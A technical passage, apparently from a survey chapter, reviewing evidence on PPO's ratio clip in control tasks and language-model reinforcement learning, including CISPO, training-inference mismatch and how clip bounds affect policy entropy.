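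The two experiments are therefore compatible. Removing the clip at settings that suit clipped PPO can ruin performance on some tasks, while removing it and retuning everything reduces performance only slightly on Hopper and Humanoid and moderately on Walker2d. So a small step can substitute for the clip, but the experiments don't show that an agent can perform well without either one.

### A wider comparison of objectives

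Andrychowicz and colleagues implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five control tasks. One experiment compared six policy objectives. For each task, they drew 2,000 random configurations, varying the objective and its settings, the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch. They trained three agents per configuration, or 30,000 in all. They reported the 95th percentile of each objective's scores, which approximates the result of a modest random search.

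PPO's objective did best on four tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. With each objective's own settings fixed at their best values, PPO still led on Humanoid and Ant, the two hardest tasks, and was among the best on the other three. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 or 0.3 worked reasonably well on all five tasks, though 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some.

The plain surrogate that PPO-NoClip maximizes was not among the six, but V-trace comes close. For each sampled action, the gradient of the plain surrogate is

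$$r_t\, A_t\, \nabla \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

V-trace caps $r_t$ at a value that Andrychowicz and colleagues set between 1 and 2. This limits an action's weight but never sets it to zero. V-trace and the ordinary policy gradient, which omits the ratio, did worst on all five tasks.

This is better evidence for the clip than the 2017 ablation, because the sweep included learning rates down to 0.00003, lower than PPO-NoClip's on Walker2d and Hopper. But Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the other settings close to PPO's defaults and scored agents by their average reward throughout training. A low learning rate lowers this average more than it lowers final reward, which Engstrom and colleagues used. The clip may therefore do more to speed up learning than to raise final reward.

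Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that trust-region optimization is crucial, and say that all the objectives except V-trace and the ordinary policy gradient include it. They use the term loosely, because one of the objectives they count only raises the log-probability of every action with a positive advantage. If half of the old policy's probability at a state is on such actions, the best policy for this objective doubles their probabilities and gives all other actions zero probability. The KL divergence from new to old policy is then 0.69 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is infinite. The objective has a definite optimum tied to the old policy, which the plain surrogate lacks, but that optimum is far outside the region allowed by a limit on every ratio.

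*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning? A Large-Scale Empirical Study* tested adding KL penalties and constraints to PPO and found no clear benefit except on HalfCheetah, where the choice of limit made little difference. The paper conjectures that clipping already enforces a trust region, which would make the extra terms redundant. Every experiment in the study also varied the learning rate, so good learning rates could explain the result equally well.

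The study also supports Engstrom and colleagues' view that implementation details matter. Initializing the policy's last layer with weights 100 times smaller raised the reward on Humanoid by 66%, and observation normalization was crucial on every task but Hopper.

### Failures that a KL penalty avoids

Differences between clipping and other limits on policy change may not show up in the standard control tasks. Hsu and colleagues built small artificial tasks to expose these differences, and two of the tasks concern clipping.

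In the first task, the agent chooses a single number. The reward is 1 if the number is between −1.0 and −0.8 and 0 otherwise, with noise added. A normally distributed policy quickly moves to the rewarded interval and narrows around it. After about ten rounds, the policy jumps out of the interval and does not return.

The jump comes from the gradient of a narrow normal distribution. For an action $k$ standard deviations from the mean, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $k/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Under plain gradient ascent, one such action moves the mean by a number of standard deviations proportional to $k/\sigma^2$. Narrowing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 makes this movement 100 times larger and the resulting KL divergence 10,000 times larger. The clip doesn't limit this step, and afterwards it removes gradients without pulling the policy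 back. With a KL penalty, the same jump produces a large gradient in the opposite direction, so the policy can return before the next batch.

The second task has 100 actions and a softmax policy, the kind that language models use. Half of the actions give no reward, almost all the others give about 0.5, and one gives 1. Clipped PPO converged to actions with a reward of about 0.5 in about half of the runs. With a penalty on the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, all 20 runs found the best action.

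Hsu and colleagues explain that whenever the sample misses the best action, the clipped objective raises the probabilities of the mediocre ones as far as it can. An idealized clip has another weakness even when the sample includes every action. The average reward starts at 0.255, so the mediocre actions have an advantage of about 0.245 and the best one has 0.745. The clip removes the gradient of both at a ratio of 1.2, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The KL penalty instead multiplies each probability by $e^{A/\beta}$, up to normalization, where $A$ is the advantage and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength, so the best action gains on the others.

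Both demonstrations use a learning rate of 0.1, which Hsu and colleagues chose so that failures would appear quickly. In the second task, clipping failed in about half of the runs at that rate and in 15% at a rate 100 times lower, so the learning rate accounts for much of the problem but not all of it. The penalty was also unreliable with 1,000 actions. Runs with the penalty found the best action about 30% of the time, compared with less than 10% for runs with clipping.

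On the usual control tasks, the penalty's advantage mostly disappears. Schulman and colleagues found that the best KL penalty scored 0.74, against 0.82 for the clip. Hsu and colleagues found that the penalty did as well as the clip or better on most of eight tasks, but only after they replaced the normal distribution with a beta distribution, which covers a bounded range. The beta distribution also doubled clipped PPO's reward on Humanoid, another large effect from a detail outside the objective.

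### Stopping a round early

A trainer can also limit policy change by measuring it and ending the round when it becomes too large. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six standard control tasks and three harder humanoid tasks, with five runs per result.

In experiments on Ant, a control task with a four-legged body, clipping did not bound PPO's probability ratios when the learning rate was constant. PPO performed best on Ant with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a learning rate that fell linearly to zero, but sampled ratios still ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. More passes over each batch widened this spread, even with the same clip range and learning-rate schedule.

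Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO) is an alternative that maximizes the unclipped surrogate objective. After each pass, it averages $|r_t-1|$ over the sampled actions and ends the round if the average exceeds 0.25. This threshold corresponds to a mean total variation distance of about 0.125, slightly looser than the 0.1 that perfect clipping would give. Averaging lets errors from single draws cancel, which PPO's per-action test does not. But ESPO can overshoot the threshold, because it measures the change only after each pass and does not undo the last one.

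Sun and colleagues derive the method from a bound in which the true improvement is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}[r_tA_t]-\frac{\gamma A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}|r_t-1|\right).$$

They call this a monotonic improvement guarantee, and say that its penalty would make steps too small in practice. With exact advantages and the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99, the penalty is 99 times the largest possible surrogate gain, so it would rule out every step. Qi and colleagues' bound on average TV would do so for the same reason. The guarantee motivates monitoring $|r_t-1|$, but the threshold of 0.25 comes from experiments.

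The experiments are more persuasive. ESPO beat PPO and TRPO by a large margin on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d, and also beat them on all three harder tasks. Sun and colleagues then tested PPO with both the clip and a rule that stops each round once the estimated KL reaches 0.01 nats. The rule greatly improved PPO on Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup, and kept the ratios in a much narrower range. If the clip alone had held the policy inside a useful trust region, adding the rule should have made little difference.

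Having a stopping rule mattered more than which statistic it used, although a threshold on $|r_t-1|$ gave better and more consistent rewards than one on KL. If an update shifts a normal policy equally at every state, an average $|r_t-1|$ of 0.25 corresponds to a KL of about 0.05 nats, which was also the best KL threshold overall. The two rules produced similar ranges of ratios, but the average $|r_t-1|$ was much smaller when the KL rule stopped an update. This suggests that a few large changes were enough to reach the KL threshold, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the $|r_t-1|$ rule spreads the change more evenly.

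These results conflict with Andrychowicz and colleagues' finding that extra KL terms rarely help PPO. The difference may come from tuning. Sun and colleagues searched over PPO's clip range but list one initial learning rate and up to 20 passes per batch for all their experiments. PPO's ratios depended strongly on the number of passes, so a baseline with fewer passes or a lower learning rate might have needed early stopping less.

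The studies also disagree about annealing. Sun and colleagues report that PPO quickly stops improving on complex tasks without it. Annealing was also one of the three optimizations that mattered in the 16-configuration ablation. Andrychowicz and colleagues, however, found small gains on most tasks and a 15% gain on Ant. Annealing mainly changes late training, so an average over the whole run would understate its benefit.

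### What carries over to language models

These agents differ greatly from language models in ways that affect clipping. Their networks are small and start from random weights. At the default settings of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a round takes 320 gradient steps, from ten passes over 2,048 actions in minibatches of 64. The clip can affect every step after the first, and PPO checks each action against the clip range ten times. Language model training often takes between one and 16 steps per round and may check each token only once. Its learning rates are also much lower, commonly around 0.000001, although the same learning rate can change the policy by different amounts in networks of such different sizes.

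Some of the code-level optimizations have no direct counterpart in language model training. A pretrained model doesn't need a special initialization, and its inputs are tokens, so there are no observations to normalize. GRPO also divides rewards by a standard deviation, but it has no value network whose scale the rewards must match. Learning-rate schedules and gradient clipping still apply.

The jump away from the rewarded interval depends on a narrow normal distribution. For a softmax policy, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to any one logit is never larger than 1, so it can't grow without limit as the policy becomes more confident, as it can with a normal distribution. The 100-action task is closer to language modelling, but it has a single state and starts with equal probabilities, while a pretrained model already favours a few plausible tokens.

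Gradient noise may also differ between control tasks and language model training. When Sun and colleagues averaged PPO's gradients over ten parallel workers, its reward rose substantially on Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup, and they suggest that large-scale training may explain PPO's success in games. Language model batches are also large, which could make a separate limit on each update less important.

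In control tasks, how much the clip appears to help depends on whether researchers retune the learning rate after removing it. Of the lessons from control tasks, this one applies most directly to language models. A language model experiment that removes the clip but keeps the old learning rate measures the clip's usefulness only at that rate, and another limit on policy change might replace the clip.

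## What happens when the clip is removed in language model training

The first direct test with language models suggested that developers could switch the clip off. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train models of about 7 billion parameters to summarize forum posts and answer users' questions, with reward models trained on human preferences. Switching off both the ratio clip and PPO's separate clip on value estimates made no meaningful difference to the reward. While it was on, the ratio clip affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, for every combination of model and dataset.

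Ahmadian and colleagues then also removed the ratio and stopped using the value network to smooth the advantages over time. These changes turn PPO into an ordinary policy gradient, and the reward rose slightly.

### Why removal did no harm in preference training

These runs took two gradient steps per batch at a learning rate of 0.000001. All ratios equal 1 on the first step, so the clip could act only on the second. If the 5% is an average over both steps, the clip zeroed less than 10% of the loss on the second step.

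Without the clip, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.25 contributes a gradient 1.25 times its starting size instead of no gradient. But the round then ends and the current policy replaces the old one, so the token contributes no more gradient from that batch. Removing the ratio also has little effect, because most ratios are still close to 1 after a single small step.

In the control tasks, agents without the clip needed learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than agents with it. Ahmadian and colleagues tried rates of 0.00001 and 0.000001 for both PPO and the ordinary policy gradient, and used the lower one for both. That rate was low enough that the clip had little effect.

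The researchers attribute the stability of training without the clip mainly to starting from a pretrained model. After the first token of a response, their model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16. They argue that this concentration makes destructively large gradient updates much less likely than in a network that starts from random weights.

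Other features of the set-up also limited policy change. The reward included a KL penalty that discouraged the model from moving away from the reference policy in every round. The responses were also short, which left little room for small per-token changes to compound. On the question-answering task, they averaged 16.5 tokens for the Llama model trained with PPO and 39 for the one trained with the ordinary policy gradient. The experiment therefore removed only one of several limits, and that limit seldom took effect in this setting.

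The ordinary policy gradient also won more comparisons than PPO when GPT-4 judged the responses, by 52.3% to 32.0% for the Llama model. This gap is weak evidence about the clip's effect, because the two methods also estimated advantages differently.

### A test designed to expose instability

Reasoning models write much longer responses and are often trained without a reference penalty. Qi and colleagues tested whether the clip is still unnecessary under these conditions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable algorithm should therefore approach 100% accuracy on them, and if a run falls well short, the cause is a failure of optimization rather than a limit of the model's ability.

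Each round used 64 problems with eight responses each and took four gradient steps. The context length was limited to 8,000 tokens. The learning rate was on the order of 0.000001, as in the preference experiments. Qi and colleagues trained in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps few significant digits, because they wanted numerical problems to show.

One experiment tested two methods without a clip. The first multiplies each token's gradient by its full ratio, with the inference engine's probability in the denominator. The second caps this weight at 3 but never sets it to zero. In both runs, the gap between the trainer's and the inference engine's probabilities grew, and performance then collapsed. A method that blocks updates based on an estimate of the divergence, instead of the ratio, kept the gap small and reached a nearly perfect reward.

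Qi and colleagues also ran GRPO with clip-higher, using a range of 0.8 to 1.28, and do not list it among the methods that collapsed in this test. In a larger experiment on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts base model with 30 billion parameters, GRPO with clip-higher was more stable than the capped weights, which collapsed suddenly, but it learned more slowly than the divergence-based method. On a version of the model that had already been through reasoning training, GRPO with clip-higher collapsed despite keeping the clip.

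The plot for the larger runs shows the average absolute difference between the inference engine's and the trainer's probabilities. Both use the weights that generated the batch, so the curve measures training-inference mismatch, not how far an update moved the policy.

### The few updates that mattered

To find the cause of the collapse, Qi and colleagues started from the unstable method with full weights and added the smallest restriction that would stabilize it. The restriction sets a token's gradient to zero if its advantage is negative and

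$$\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid s_t) \ge \delta.$$

Training was stable with $\delta = 0.5$ but eventually collapsed with $\delta = 0.8$. Updates past the 0.5 threshold made up at most 0.5% of the total, and the reward fluctuated more when their share rose. Blocking these updates prevented the collapse, which is much better evidence that they cause it than the correlation alone, because instability could also produce such updates.

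The inference engine gave these tokens a high probability. A probability can fall by 0.5 only if it started at 0.5 or more, and the ratio is then at most 0.5. A token that goes from 0.9 to 0.3 has a ratio of 0.33. The ordinary clip with the rollout policy in the denominator would remove the gradient of all these tokens, because they have a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.8. It would also remove the gradient of a negative-advantage token that had gone from 0.01 to 0.007, whose gradient the smaller restriction keeps.

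The unclipped gradient does little to slow such a fall at first. For a token with advantage −1, its size with respect to the token's own logit is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}}.$$

If the token started at probability 0.9, the downward push on it grows from 0.10 to 0.28 as its probability falls to 0.5, then shrinks to 0.23 at 0.3. Qi and colleagues suggest that pushing down a token the model considers probable damages what the model has learned, though they did not test this explanation separately.

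The formula also shows why capping the weight at 3 did not help. The cap affects only ratios above 3, and the harmful updates all have ratios of 0.5 or less. The capped version collapsed sooner than the uncapped one. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap biases the update by weakening the gradients of rare tokens, whose ratios vary most.

In the paper's experiment, the restriction that stabilized training places no limit on tokens with positive advantages and leaves at least 99.5% of updates unchanged, so it doesn't keep the policy within any set divergence from the old one. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that a trust region is essential even at very small learning rates. The experiment also used one small model and a number format chosen to cause problems.

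### Capping the weight and keeping the gradient

The capped method is better known as CISPO, short for Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling. The AI company MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) and used it to train a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. For each token, CISPO maximizes

$$\text{sg}\big(\min(r_t,\,c)\big)\,A_t \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid s_t),$$

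where $c$ is the cap and sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the trainer to treat the weight as a constant when differentiating. Below the cap, the gradient is the same as that of PPO's surrogate with no clip. The table gives the factor that multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability, for a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28 and a cap of 3.

| Advantage | Ratio | Clipped objective | No clip, no cap | CISPO |
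|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| +1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| −1 | 5 | −5 | −5 | −3 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

CISPO is stricter than PPO in one case, when a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen far. It still updates on tokens whose gradient PPO would set to zero.

MiniMax adopted it because the clip seemed to block useful learning. In early experiments with GRPO, the model failed to develop long chains of reasoning, and *MiniMax-M1* traces this to words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait". The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios rose quickly and the clip removed them from the update after the first gradient step of a round. Raising the upper edge of the clip range, as DAPO does, helped less in MiniMax's set-up, which took 16 gradient steps per batch. If each response appears in only one of the 16 minibatches, a token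 that the clip removes loses its only gradient of the round.

MiniMax, which developed CISPO, compared the methods by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on the same mathematics problems with each one. CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in half as many training steps. This result is evidence about learning speed and doesn't measure how far the policy moved.

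*MiniMax-M1* describes CISPO as abandoning the trust region constraint. A later report from the company, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), keeps the method but says that the cap prevents excessively large policy updates. The cap limits how much one token can contribute to one gradient, but a good token with a ratio of 5 still gets three times its starting gradient at every step, so its probability keeps rising until the updates on that batch end. Lambert more accurately describes the cap as accepting some bias to reduce variance, since it distorts the average gradient slightly so that a few extreme ratios can't dominate it.

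In control tasks, V-trace, which caps the weight in the same way, was one of the two worst objectives that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried. But their agents took 320 gradient steps per round by default, twenty times as many as MiniMax, so the missing limit had far more steps in which to affect training.

### Stable training at large scale

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that long runs can do without the clip. Khatri and colleagues used CISPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. The algorithm they started from had no KL penalty. They also trained a much larger mixture-of-experts model for 50,000 GPU-hours. In both runs, performance on held-out problems closely followed a curve fitted to the earlier part of training, and a collapse like the one in the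 1.5-billion-parameter test would have been an obvious departure from that curve.

They also compared losses directly by fitting a curve, for each loss, to the share of held-out problems the model solved and estimating the level at which it would flatten out. That level was much higher for CISPO than for DAPO's clipped loss. GSPO, which clips whole responses, did nearly as well as CISPO, so CISPO's advantage over DAPO doesn't show that all clipping is harmful.

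The training set-up probably also made it safer to drop the clip. The generators continuously sent responses to the trainer, which took only one gradient step on each new batch before passing on its updated weights. The responses could be stale, but the trainer could get at most eight steps ahead of the generators.

Second, Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit precision on both the trainer and the generators for the final layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities. Small numerical differences are especially pronounced in this layer. The change raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. MiniMax had used the same fix after finding that a precision mismatch stopped its model's reward from growing.

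This gain is large enough to complicate the comparison with DAPO. Khatri and colleagues tested each change separately on a baseline that used DAPO's clip. The clip's ratio had the generator's probabilities in the denominator, so numerical mismatch alone could trigger it. The precision fix appears to have raised the clipped baseline's ceiling to 0.61, the same as that of their full recipe with CISPO. Part of CISPO's advantage may therefore come from avoiding DAPO clipping triggered by numerical errors.

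The two sets of results conflict less directly than they seem to. Qi and colleagues took four steps per batch in a format chosen to produce mismatch, while Khatri and colleagues took one step per batch after removing much of the mismatch. Neither group ran the 1.5-billion-parameter test with the clip off and the precision fix on, which would settle the matter.

### Which policy the limit should refer to

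A developer who keeps some limit still has to choose whether to measure policy change against the old probabilities recomputed in the trainer or those the inference engine reported.

Qi and colleagues find that the limit must be measured from the inference engine's probabilities. A PPO variant that clipped on recomputed ratios collapsed in their test. The divergence-based method, which had been successful, also collapsed when they changed only the policy it measured from. The restriction on drops of 0.5 or more failed with recomputed probabilities too. Using the inference engine's probabilities also avoids recomputation, which they put at about 25% of training.

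An earlier paper by researchers at OpenAI argues nearly the opposite. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2022), point out that PPO uses the old policy for two purposes. It corrects for the data having come from a different policy, which requires the policy that generated the data. It also limits how fast the policy changes, and for this, they argue, any recent policy will do. They call the policy that generated the data "irrelevant to the justification" for limiting updates. Their version of the objective separates the two:

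$$\frac{\pi_{\text{recent}}}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}}\,\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{recent}}}.$$

The fraction in front corrects for the source of the data, and the clip refers only to the recent policy. Researchers still use this form. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), for example, includes a version among its language model baselines.

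Hilton and colleagues compared three arrangements on 16 video games, holding back data for a fixed number of rounds before training on it.

| Policy used for the correction | Policy used for the clip | Result with old data |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | Recent | Highly unstable even with slightly old data |
| Rollout | Rollout | Slower learning with slightly old data, but more stable with very old data |
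| Rollout | Recent | Little loss until the data were about eight rounds old |

Differences between the settings explain much of the disagreement. In the games, the rollout policy differed from the recent one because it was older, by a fixed delay that could not grow during training. In the language model test, the two differed because separate programs computed the probabilities differently. This difference grew during training, and a limit on how fast the policy changes can't detect that growth.

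Suppose the inference engine gave a sampled token a probability of 0.9, the trainer computes 0.3 from the same weights, and the token's advantage is negative. With recomputed probabilities, the ratio starts at 1, and the probability can fall from 0.3 to 0.24 before the clip removes the token's gradient. With the inference engine's probabilities, the ratio starts at 0.33, so the token never contributes a gradient. Using the inference engine's probabilities therefore filters out tokens on which the two programs disagree. This filtering may be why the rule worked, independent of any limit on policy change.

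The results also agree when the gap between the two policies is large. In the games, this gap was widest when the data were very old, and clipping relative to the rollout policy was then more stable. The correction in front of the objective does not account for the different states that the two policies reach, so it becomes less adequate as they move apart. Hilton and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing when the rollout policy is a slightly older copy of the same model and the probabilities are accurate. When the mismatch is serious, the evidence favours measuring policy change from the rollout policy.

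### What decides whether removal is safe

The table compares the main runs without a clip. The last column describes how training went, because none of these studies reports the full KL divergence between the old and new policies.

| Run | Gradient steps per batch | Treatment of mismatch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 2 | Not a focus of the study | No loss of reward |
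| Qi and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 4 | Low precision, to expose problems | Collapse |
| *MiniMax-M1* | 16 | Higher precision in the final layer | Faster learning than with DAPO's clip |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 1, on data up to 8 steps old | Higher precision in the final layer | Stable for 7,400 steps |

Within the range of 1 to 16 gradient steps per batch, the number of steps doesn't separate the runs that worked from the one that collapsed. MiniMax's runs took the most steps but weren't the least stable. More steps do give the probabilities of unclipped tokens more time to change, and the results on the control tasks show that this can matter a lot at hundreds of steps.

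Staleness doesn't distinguish these cases either. Khatri and colleagues tried several limits on how many steps the trainer could run ahead of the generators, and a limit of eight worked best. How much the policy changes over those steps is probably what matters.

Mismatch fits the pattern best. The two large-scale efforts that reduced it succeeded without a clip, and training collapsed in the test that deliberately exposed it. The comparison is loose because the runs also differ in model, data, response length and batch size. But the anchor experiments also support this explanation, since a limit that did not account for the mismatch failed in all three versions.

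Partial removal can also take away the wrong part of the clip. With a symmetric range, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 puts the upper edge at 2 and the lower edge at zero, which no ratio can cross. Good tokens can still lose their gradient, but bad tokens never do, however far their probability falls. These unclipped updates to bad tokens caused the collapse in the 1.5-billion-parameter test. A developer who wants to let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further can raise only the upper edge instead.

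The preference runs succeeded and the reasoning test failed, but both used learning rates of about 0.000001, so the learning rate can't explain the difference. It does determine how much the clip limits updates in a given set-up. Hilton and colleagues call it by far the most important setting to tune and suggest using the clip fraction to check it. A fraction well above 10% with one pass over each batch, or 20% with several, often means that the learning rate is too high. Removing the clip at that point without lowering the rate removes an active limit. A low fraction is less conclusive about whether the clip matters, since the updates that caused the collapse were at most one in 200.

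## What happens when the clip bounds are moved

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced clip-higher, which raises only the upper edge of the clip range. The paper trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics problems. With GRPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, the policy's entropy fell quickly, and the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. Identical responses earn identical rewards, so their advantages are zero and they give GRPO no training signal. With clip-higher, *DAPO* kept epsilon-low at 0.2 and raised epsilon-high to 0.28, for a range of 0.8 to 1.28.

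### More room for rare tokens

Yu and colleagues argue for clip-higher because a ratio limit affects tokens unevenly. The symmetric range clips a good token that starts at probability 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, but never clips one that starts at 0.9. They conclude that the upper bound limits increases in unlikely tokens, which the model needs to explore new solutions, but not in likely ones. In their runs, the tokens clipped at the upper bound had a mean probability below 0.2.

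The wider range raises the limit for the token at 0.01 only from 0.012 to 0.0128, a much smaller absolute increase than for a token at 0.5, whose limit rises from 0.60 to 0.64. For rare tokens, the difference builds up over many rounds. If the clip held exactly and the token at 0.01 gained as much as it could in every round, its probability would pass 0.5 after 22 rounds under the symmetric range and after 16 under the wider one.

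Yu and colleagues left epsilon-low unchanged because they expected a larger value to push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. Neither setting changes the two cases where PPO's clip has no effect, which the four-sided bound was designed to cover.

DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, filtering out overlong responses raised the score to 36%, and clip-higher raised it to 38%. Three further changes brought it to 50%. AIME has 30 problems, so the two points from clip-higher amount to 0.6 of a problem. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the differences between training runs. Clip-higher had a clearer effect on entropy, which fell towards zero without it and stayed well above zero with it.

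The clip range does not confine token ratios, and raising its upper edge from 1.2 to 1.28, as clip-higher does, doesn't change that. If the range did confine every token's ratio, clip-higher would loosen the trust region only slightly. The largest possible KL divergence would rise from 0.020 to 0.027 nats, and the largest possible total variation distance from 0.1 to 0.117. The KL divergence would reach 0.027 nats with 7/12 of the old probability at a ratio of 0.8 and 5/12 at 1.28.

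### Why the two edges have opposite effects on entropy

A policy's entropy is the average surprise of its tokens, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. Raising the probability of a token with above-average surprise spreads the distribution out, and lowering that probability concentrates it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts updates into four kinds on this basis.

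| Token | Advantage | Effect on entropy | When the symmetric clip removes the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Positive | Lowers it | Never, if the token started above 0.83 |
| Rare | Positive | Raises it | Once the probability has risen by 20% |
| Rare | Negative | Lowers it | Once the probability has fallen by 20% |
| Likely | Negative | Raises it | Once the probability has fallen by 20% |

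A rare token's ratio changes easily, so most of the updates clipping removes are for rare tokens. The updates removed at the upper bound would have raised entropy, and those removed at the lower bound would have lowered it.

Hao and colleagues tested the classification on one kind of token at a time, intervening on 10% of the tokens of that kind. They counted tokens with a probability above 0.8 as likely and those below 0.2 as rare. Entropy rose both when they doubled the weight of updates that should raise it and when they removed updates that should lower it.

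*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives the clip's effect for a simplified policy in which every token in every state has its own logit. For a token drawn from the current policy, the paper defines $X$ as the event that the token's ratio is below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $Y$ as the event that it is above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. The clip removes the token's gradient in $X$ if the advantage is negative and in $Y$ if the advantage is positive.

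The derivation takes the entropy change that an unclipped update would cause and subtracts the part due to the updates the clip removes. The result is simplest for the natural policy gradient, a version of the algorithm that multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its expected push. For a small step, the entropy change at a state is proportional to

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(S-H)]}_{\text{without the clip}} + \underbrace{p\,\mathbb{E}[A^-(S-H)\mid X]}_{\text{lower clip}} - \underbrace{q\,\mathbb{E}[A^+(S-H)\mid Y]}_{\text{upper clip}}.$$

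Here $S$ is the token's surprise, $H$ is the entropy, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of $X$ and $Y$. $A^+$ is the advantage when it is positive, $A^-$ is the size of the advantage when it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The ordinary policy gradient gives a similar formula in which the token's probability is also a weight.

If the clipped tokens are more surprising than average, the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip lowers it. Suppose a state has one token with probability 0.9 and ten with probability 0.01 each. The average surprise, which is the entropy, is 0.56 nats, while each rare token has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Entropy therefore stays higher when the lower clip stops a rare token's probability from falling, and lower when the upper clip stops it from rising.

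The same formula gives the effect of moving the bounds. Increasing either epsilon makes the corresponding clip act less often, which lowers entropy for epsilon-low and raises it for epsilon-high. In the title *Clip-Low Increases Entropy*, "clip-low" means that the lower clip is active, not that epsilon-low is larger.

These signs depend on the shape of the distribution. In a uniform policy every token's surprise equals the entropy, so both clip terms are zero. Park and colleagues trained a model with freshly initialized weights, whose policy is close to uniform, and its entropy stayed roughly constant under random rewards.

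For pretrained models, they prove the signs assuming that one token holds nearly all the probability at a state. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the top token must have at least about 98.7%. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the top token had at least 99% at 63% of the visited states before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The condition therefore covers most states, but probably not those where the clip acts most, since Qi and colleagues found that many clipped tokens come from high-entropy states. The proof also assumes that the policy has taken only one step since the start of the round, on a single sampled token, which is the top one. The experiments are better evidence for the signs in real training.

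### Random rewards and a one-step test

Random rewards isolate the clip's effect on entropy. If the advantage is independent of the response and equally likely to be positive or negative, the first term in the formula averages to zero, so any systematic change in entropy from a small step must come from the clip.

Park and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way. Raising epsilon-high or lowering epsilon-low increased entropy, and the opposite changes reduced it. With both set to 0.2, the upper clip had the stronger effect and entropy fell. Entropy also fell under random rewards in Llama and OLMo models.

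In these runs, the clip causes a policy change that does not come from the rewards. It removes more of the updates that would raise entropy than of those that would lower it, so the remaining updates make the policy more certain on average. Each removal shrinks the batch's gradient or changes its direction, but over many rounds the imbalance can add up to a large change in the policy.

In their most carefully controlled test, Park and colleagues studied a single update of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with real advantages. They first took one ordinary step with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, and then made four copies of the model and the optimizer's state. The copies took their next step on the same data and differed only in which clips were active: the lower, the upper, both or neither.

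| Clip switched on | Entropy change with the other clip off | Entropy change with the other clip on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

This test removes the theory's two main simplifications, because the model's tokens share weights and the optimizer carries momentum from the first step. The signs still match the formula. With both clips on, entropy ended about 0.0009 lower than with neither. The difference is small for one step, but training takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

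In a full run with real rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the upper clip again gave higher entropy than the symmetric range, and removing the lower clip gave lower entropy. Entropy still fell during training without the upper clip, although the same setting had raised it under random rewards. Training on correct answers makes a model more certain for reasons unrelated to clipping, so the bounds control only part of the change in entropy.

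### Moving one edge at a time

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared five settings on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model. The table orders them from highest to lowest entropy. The last two columns give the largest possible TV and KL divergence at a state if every token's ratio stays within the range. The largest possible TV is $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\varepsilon_{\text{high}}/(\varepsilon_{\text{low}}+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$.

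| Epsilon-low | Epsilon-high | Entropy during training | Largest TV | Largest KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | Rose | 0.117 | 0.027 |
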